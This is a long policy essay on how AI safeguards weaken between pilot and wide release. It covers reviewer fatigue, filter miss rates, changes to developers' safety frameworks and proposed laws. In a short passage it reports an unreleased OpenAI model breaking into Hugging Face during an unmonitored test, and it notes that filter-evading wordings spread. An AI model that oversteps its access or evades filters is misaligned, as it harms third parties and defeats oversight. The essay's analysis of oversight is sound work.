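In everyday use, many people stop checking each step. Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* reports Anthropic's finding that users of its coding agent approve 93% of permission requests. New users let the agent run without requests in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* adds that experienced users also interrupt the agent more often when something seems wrong. They may have moved from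 approving steps to watching for trouble, which could well be a better use of their time. The approval rate can't show whether this or fatigue explains the pattern, because nobody knows how many requests deserved a refusal.

### Why reviewers catch some errors and miss others

Reviewers do best when they have information the system lacks. Hotline staff in Allegheny County had the phone call, and before robodebt, Australian compliance officers could demand pay records from an employer. A Met officer who checks an alert mostly has the same two pictures as the software. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* notes that people with AI help were no more accurate than the AI alone in any of the earlier face-matching studies it discusses. So it is not very surprising that London officers caught at most a third of the false alerts before approaching anyone.

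Reviewers also need to find out when they were wrong. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis and found that most of the experiments never told participants how their decisions had turned out. There was tentative evidence that results were better in those that did. Explanations of the AI's advice were associated with better results when participants also got this feedback, and with worse results when they didn't. Few of the reviewers in the eight cases would have had much feedback; a caseworker who approves a fraudulent advance, for example, may never hear of it.

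People defer to an AI's output when checking it is slow, when it looks finished, and when a long run of earlier cases was fine. How much they defer also seems to depend on the task, the interface and whether anyone holds the reviewer to account, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The British welfare department's decision to hide the risk score from caseworkers addresses one part of this problem.

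Human review may get worse over time even if the workload stays the same. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that long use of AI weakens the skills overseers need. If they are right, the Allegheny result may not last, because new staff will have learned the job with the score in front of them. Theirs is a position paper and doesn't follow any group of reviewers over the years. A pilot of a few months is unlikely to detect such a decline, and none of the eight cases has published data on it.

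### What happens to social programmes after the trial

Social programmes often look worse once they grow. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) compares two sets of trials of nudges, which are small changes such as a reworded letter. In trials published in academic journals, nudges raised the share of people who did what was asked by an average of 8.7 percentage points. In 126 trials by two American units that run nudges for government, covering 23 million people, the average was 1.4 points. The paper attributes the gap mainly to selective publication. Journals prefer striking results, so the published average was too high.

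Sometimes the programme itself gets worse. *Experimental evidence on scaling up education reforms in Kenya* (Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues, 2018) compared charity-run and government-run versions of a scheme that gave schools an extra teacher on a short contract, and found that test scores rose only in the charity-run version. After good results from an experiment in Tennessee, California cut class sizes across the state in 1996 and needed many new teachers at once. *Class Size Reduction and Student Achievement* (Jepsen and Rivkin, 2009) found that smaller classes helped, but that the influx of inexperienced and uncertified teachers cancelled part of the gain.

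Software avoids some of the problems of expansion because every copy works as well as the first. London's rate of false alerts fell as the Met scanned more people. The parts that depend on staff, local data and local conditions are harder to copy. The Dutch police had to use a reduced version of their forecasting system when they piloted it outside Amsterdam. Human review has the same weakness as California's small classes. It may work well with the first few people an agency picks and less well with the hundreds it has to hire later.

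### Which cases become known

The eight cases are not a random sample. Failures are easier to find than pilots that kept their promised safeguards, because only failures lead to inquiries like the royal commission into Robodebt.

Well-known cases very likely overstate how often pilots lose important safeguards, because failures attract more publicity. To use invented numbers, if 10 of every 100 pilots lost an important safeguard, and the public learned the details of five of those and three of the other 90, then five of the eight well-known cases would be failures. That is 63%, compared with a true rate of 10%. Johnson and colleagues gathered many of their contested algorithms from databases of AI incidents, and chose among similar cases partly by how much public documentation there was. So although 24 of their 40 systems were abandoned, this doesn't show that critics usually win.

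The bias can also make erosion look rarer than it is, because erosion is easy to miss if nobody complains. The disparities in the British advances model became public only after a freedom of information request. Amsterdam's case is well known partly because the city gave journalists its code, and a more secretive city with a worse model might have attracted no attention.

Comparing legal forms is also difficult because legislatures tend to write strict rules for systems that already worry people, so the systems under a statute differ from the rest in more than their legal form. Five explanations that can each be true or false of a case allow 32 combinations, and there are only eight cases, so almost any eight cases would seem to support some explanation. The explanations are best treated as hypotheses to check in the next pilot.

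Loosening a safeguard is not always a failure. Waymo had good evidence for driving without a person at the wheel on city streets, and Anthropic had some evidence for letting Fable 5 answer everyday biology questions. Just counting weakened safeguards would group these cases with robodebt.

### When approval requirements should relax

There is a good case for reviewing less as a system proves itself. Reviewing safe decisions takes time away from doubtful ones, and people who have to approve everything may stop reading the requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, a 2026 analysis of 290 reports of agents mishandling files, found that in 80 of them the user had switched approvals off, often to avoid hundreds of requests in a session. Reports of failures can't show how risky that choice is on average, but they do suggest that an overly burdensome rule may end up giving no protection.

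*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to use evidence to decide how much human review an AI system needs. An organisation first chooses how reliable the system and its reviewers must be together. It uses one set of cases to find the policy that meets this target with the least review, then tests that policy, unchanged, on new cases. In a trial with 750 audits of medical records, two models were almost equally accurate on their own, at 72.8% and 72.5%. To reach a target of 76%, people had to review 39.2% of the first model's cases but only 29.6% of the second's, a difference that the accuracy figures alone would not have revealed. The method requires a realistic assumption about how well the reviewers perform.

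A long run without corrections can mean that the system is good or that the reviewers are not looking closely enough to notice its errors. If reviewers check 3,000 randomly chosen decisions, find nothing wrong and would have noticed every error, the operator can be 95% confident that the system errs less than once in 1,000 decisions. If they notice only 40% of errors, roughly the share of hidden faults that Dissanayake's participants fixed, the operator can be equally confident only that it errs less than once in 400.

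An operator can find out which by planting errors. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends giving reviewers proposals that are wrong but harmless, and blocking those proposals before they take effect. It also recommends recording how long reviewers take to approve proposals, how often they edit or reject them, and the quality of a sample of their reviews. If reviewers catch nearly all the planted errors and find almost no real ones, the operator has a strong argument for checking less. If they miss the planted errors, the review was already failing, and the operator should fix it or set up something better before dropping it.

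If relaxing a safeguard was justified, there would also be evidence that the operator named the required result before seeing the data, tested under conditions close to those of wider use, and had any replacement working before removing the old check. When safeguards erode, the reasons are usually different, such as cost, complaints or a competitor's launch. Those may be good reasons, but they don't show whether the protection is still needed.

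Even good evidence goes out of date when the system, its users or its surroundings change. An operator that reduces its checks should therefore keep reviewing a random sample and say in advance what result would restore full checks. Of the eight cases, California comes closest to this, because its regulator, not Waymo, will decide when the company's driverless cars can return to the freeways.

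## What the cases imply for releasing frontier models in stages

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Developers often give them to successively larger groups, with conditions at each stage, a practice called staged release. Seven of the eight cases concern other technologies, so their relevance depends on how closely a language model resembles a police camera or a welfare check.

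### How far the analogy holds

Chatbot customers have some influence because, unlike welfare applicants assessed by a fraud model, they can stop paying for a product they dislike. Their complaints helped persuade Anthropic to relax its data storage rule. But customers mostly notice the requests that a safeguard blocks, so they tend to push for looser conditions. The victims of a cyberattack are usually not customers of the model the attacker used. Like Londoners walking past a police van, they need someone to look after their interests.

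Frontier models also change much faster. The Dutch police used one forecasting system for over a decade, while Anthropic replaced Fable 5 after 12 weeks. A safeguard has little time to weaken while a single model is in use, but it can be lost when the next model replaces it. Anthropic kept its word about Mythos Preview partly because Fable 5 counted as a different model.

Competition is a bigger difference. A developer that waits for better evidence may lose customers to a less careful rival, whereas no other force would have taken over policing London if the Met had waited. This makes a company's own promises less reliable than a police force's. It also strengthens the case for outside enforcement, because a rule that binds every developer makes each one less likely to lose customers by waiting.

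The lesson from California, that loosening safeguards is safer when someone can reverse it, applies only to some models. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw access within hours. If it publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), anyone can keep a copy and remove the safeguards, so all the important testing must happen before release. Common estimates put models with published weights 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. Just Security argued that restricting Mythos Preview gave only temporary protection, partly because Chinese companies have trained their models on the output of American ones.

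### A filter that misses one request in a hundred

Suppose a filter stops 99% of harmful requests. If preview users send 100 such requests, one gets through on average. If the public sends a million after general release, about 10,000 get through, even though the filter still stops the same share.

The preview might not reveal the problem. If misses are independent, there is a 37% chance that none of the 100 requests gets through. A developer that sees no misses can be 95% confident only that the filter misses fewer than about three in 100, which could still mean about 30,000 misses in a million requests.

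An intermediate stage would help a great deal. With 1,000 harmful requests, the same filter would miss about ten, and almost certainly at least one. If someone noticed the misses, the developer could fix the filter after ten of them instead of 10,000.

Harmful requests that a filter misses are hard to find, because the filter doesn't flag them. If one request in 10,000 is harmful and the filter misses 1% of those, only one request in a million is both harmful and missed. A random check of 10,000 requests would have about a 1% chance of including one. Reviewers would do better to concentrate on suspicious accounts, such as those whose requests the filter has already blocked several times.

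In practice, a filter's misses are not independent. Once somebody finds a wording that gets past the filter, other people can copy it, and the filter may then miss nearly every request of that kind. Some misses also do far more harm than others. A developer should therefore set separate limits for the most dangerous requests and measure how quickly it can close a gap after someone finds one.

### What vetted partners can reveal

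Project Glasswing gave Anthropic good evidence of what Mythos Preview could do, because its partners ran the model on real software. It also showed how slowly developers fixed the flaws. It provided much less evidence of how the public would use the model. Security companies are unlikely to behave like criminals, because they have contracts and reputations to protect, and they also differ from teenagers and people in distress. Developers can misjudge how people will use a model. OpenAI, for example, was surprised by the amount of spam from GPT-3's users.

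Anthropic was also still building the safeguards for general release during the preview, so the partners mostly tested the model rather than those filters. Paid attackers can do some of the missing testing. A developer could also run a new filter silently on requests to an older public model, much as Amsterdam first tried Smart Check on past applications. The developer would see how the filter handles ordinary people's requests without giving them the new model. However, this would raise privacy questions and wouldn't show what people might try with a more capable model.

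Just Security argued that the partner approach suited hacking risks particularly well, because a model that finds software flaws also helps people fix them. Early access to a model that could help design a pathogen would give defenders a much smaller advantage, since vaccines take longer to produce than software updates.

Harm can also start before a model reaches any partners. In the summer of 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI later said that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the incident (Axios, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, 2026). The test had weaker protection than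 the products, the reverse of most of the other cases.

OpenAI has since made monitoring compulsory when it trains its most capable models. The system is designed to raise an alert within 30 minutes and adds about 20% to the computing required. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, sets out safeguards for research, internal use and public use. Other developers should also treat internal use as the first stage of release.

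### Who may rewrite a safety framework

A safety framework is a developer's rules for which tests and protections a model needs before deployment. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports signs of an emerging consensus that regulation should require developers to publish and implement one. How much a framework protects people depends partly on how easily the developer can change it.

The table compares Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) with OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which OpenAI said in August that it was rewriting.

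| | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves changes | The board, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of its members | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group and overseen by a board committee |
| If a rival moves first | No promise to hold back alone, but a promise to delay very capable models if it is clearly ahead or all such rivals have strong protections | May relax its requirements |
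| Outside scrutiny | Required if a risk report covers a very capable model and omits important information, or if the Trust asks for it | Largely at the company's discretion |

Both companies can therefore change their rules without anyone else's permission. Anthropic's procedure is somewhat stronger, because both the board and the Trust must approve the risk report if the company justifies going ahead largely by pointing to the risks other developers already create.

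The most important revision came in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had described a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. In Version 3.0, Anthropic no longer promised to keep that commitment regardless of what its rivals did. It argued that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. It acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen.

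The argument may be right, but it concerns competition and offers no evidence that the protection is unnecessary, so the change was erosion. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* favours honesty about constraints over promises that a company would not keep in practice, but raises the concern that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* is an essay by someone who helped develop the original idea with METR, an organisation that tests AI models. It explains that one aim was to make developers work urgently on protections. A promise that depends on rivals gives them less reason to hurry. Anthropic now publishes a roadmap of safety goals and grades its own progress, but does not treat the goals as hard commitments.

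Smaller revisions have loosened some safeguards and tightened others. In May 2025 Anthropic removed protection against sophisticated insiders from one of its security standards, eight days before it first applied that standard to a model. It reasoned that dangerous users were more likely to get around the safeguards than to steal the model. In April 2026 it gave the Trust the power to request outside review and to approve the reviewers. Anthropic published five versions of its policy between late February and early July 2026. It records what changed and usually why, so outsiders can at least follow the changes.

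OpenAI made the main change to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium risk". Under the new rules, it could release a high-risk model with suitable safeguards, and would consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI said in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it would first confirm that the risks had really changed and would publicly announce any adjustment. It presented the revision as a sharper focus on the most serious risks, with stronger requirements for reducing them. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique posted online, found the new structure more sensible but argued that it committed OpenAI to little, because it didn't specify how certain the company had to be that its safeguards worked.

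The framework had practical effects in 2026. OpenAI paused some training after two developments described in its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*: the Hugging Face incident and early signs that Astra might have critical hacking abilities. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra was its first model at the critical level. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced a broad release two days later, with stronger protections.

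OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which includes evaluations by the UK AI Security Institute and the testing organisation Apollo Research, is dated the same day as the release, so the public had no time to examine that evidence before the launch. It is unclear whether OpenAI has finished rewriting the framework, and there is a dispute over who carries it out. According to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but the company says the team still exists.

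Google DeepMind also controls changes to its own Frontier Safety Framework. In the February 2025 version, the company said its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. That September, it expanded the framework to cover risks from manipulation and from models that interfere with human control, and extended safety reviews to large-scale internal use. The 2025 versions left decisions about outside testing mostly to the company.

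All three developers have made some of their protections depend on what rivals do. Each exception is understandable on its own, but together they could let one company's careless release loosen everyone's rules.

### What European and Californian law can fix in place

Article 60 of the EU's AI Act covers real-world tests of certain high-risk AI systems, such as those used in welfare and policing. The tester needs an approved plan and normally the informed consent of the people involved, though special rules apply to the police. A test can last up to six months, with one extension of up to six more, and the tester must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. The Act leaves the detailed contents of the plan to the European Commission, which could adopt Yeung and Li's advice to fix the criteria for success in advance. But the article doesn't require approval for a preview of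 a general-purpose model, so it would suit a system like Smart Check better than Mythos Preview.

The Act sets separate duties for developers of general-purpose models. If a model poses "systemic risk", its developer must test it, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The developer doesn't need a licence before release, but the Commission can fine it and order it to restrict or withdraw the model. A voluntary code of practice gives more detail and generally expects outside evaluation, with exceptions for models similar to ones already shown to be safe.

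California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act takes a simpler approach by requiring large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and explain any material change. The state can seek penalties if a company breaks its own rules, but the company can still lower the standard by amending the framework.

Legal duties seem to have affected which risks OpenAI covers. In 2025 the company stopped assessing persuasion as a risk under its Preparedness Framework and said it would rely on terms of service and monitoring. A year later it published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), to explain how its practices fit the Californian and European rules. This framework includes "harmful manipulation" as a risk category, probably because the European code requires signatories to consider it.

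### The three American bills

Members of the US Congress have proposed going further. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals, none of which was law as of early December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
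|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Main control | Evaluations, without binding federal safety standards | Approval before release | Government safety standards before internal or public use |

MONITOR is the closest to California's system for driverless cars. Hashim and colleagues say it would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. A licence that covered only release would not have applied to the OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face, whereas SAFE would also cover internal use. It would hold developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties, which would give some protection to people who never agreed to the product's terms.

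SAFE's main weakness is that most of its measures would take 18 months to start, although the government could issue emergency orders almost immediately. At its recent pace, Anthropic would release six or seven new versions of Fable in that time.

The bills also differ on who should do the testing. The July version of FRONTIER already required independent audits and transparency reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman, head of Fathom, argued that a competitive market of independent verifiers would cope with fast-changing technology better than fixed rules. But competition could also lead verifiers to please the companies that hire them. Commenting on an earlier proposal, Institute for Security and Technology (2026) suggested that government testing might be faster and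 more independent while there were only about five leading developers. It warned that an approval requirement is only as effective as the testing agency's ability to keep up with new models.

Frontier developers may face some outside checks before any of the bills becomes law. A White House body called the SI Force has told them to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. It will matter more whether the auditors can delay a release than whether companies meet the deadline.

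### What strict stages cost

Delaying a useful model can also cause harm. Axios reported that OpenAI acknowledged its limits on Astra's hacking abilities would stop some agencies and businesses from fixing weaknesses in their own systems. Similarly, a filter could block legitimate medical research on dangerous diseases.

Limited access also gives its recipients an advantage. Just Security warned that schools, hospitals and utilities with little money for security might have to rely on a few large technology companies with early access to the best models. Most of the first Glasswing partners were American, and European governments questioned why a private American company should make decisions that affected their security. The US government reportedly opposed Anthropic's plan to admit about 70 more organisations.

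These are good arguments against long stages and against letting a developer choose its favourites, but weaker ones against having stages at all. A developer can publish its criteria for access and reserve places for hospitals and foreign governments, or offer a narrow service such as Anthropic's code scanning to many more people. It should also be able to say what it expects to learn or finish during each stage. Another month's delay would have little point if it produced no new evidence and no better protection.

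### Conditions that are harder to lose

Developers should tie conditions to what a model can do and who can use it, rather than to whether it is called a "preview". A company might promise to withhold any model that can attack well-protected systems by itself from unverified users until the model's filters pass a specified test. That promise would have covered Fable 5 as well as Mythos Preview. Such abilities are hard to measure, however. Anthropic revised its threshold for automated AI research in both April and July 2026 and admits that the threshold has been hard to make precise. The company making the promise should therefore also specify what happens when the measurements are inconclusive.

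Before each expansion, the developer should publish its evaluation, including the result it had said in advance would stop the release. Publishing two weeks ahead would give outsiders some time to find mistakes. For a model that is replaced after 12 weeks, that delay would take up a sixth of its time as the company's best, which is a substantial loss. The developer could withhold details that would help attackers, as long as an independent reviewer saw them. If defenders urgently needed the model, an emergency exception could let some of them start earlier.

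An outside reviewer should also be able to object before the launch. Amsterdam's Participation Council and London's ethics panel could only advise. A full veto, however, might make the reviewer too cautious, because people would blame it for a bad release but seldom credit it for the benefits of a good one. As a compromise, an objection could delay the release by 30 days unless the company's board publicly overruled it and gave reasons. The reviewer would need early access, enough staff, and income that didn't depend on the developer. Anthropic's policy already calls for independent reviewers, but it gives them 30 days to comment and does not yet require them to finish before the board considers the report.

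Finally, developers should practise returning to an earlier stage of a release. When the US government restricted Fable 5 in June, Anthropic could comply only by cutting off everyone. California's DMV now has narrower ways to restrict driverless cars, and developers could build similar ones for their models, with separate controls for each ability, customer group and country. They could test these controls on a small share of willing customers and measure how long it takes to move those customers to an older model. Keeping the older model ready uses computers that could be earning money, and customers such as hospitals would need their own backup plans. None of this works once a developer has published a model's weights, so models released that way should have to pass much stricter tests first.
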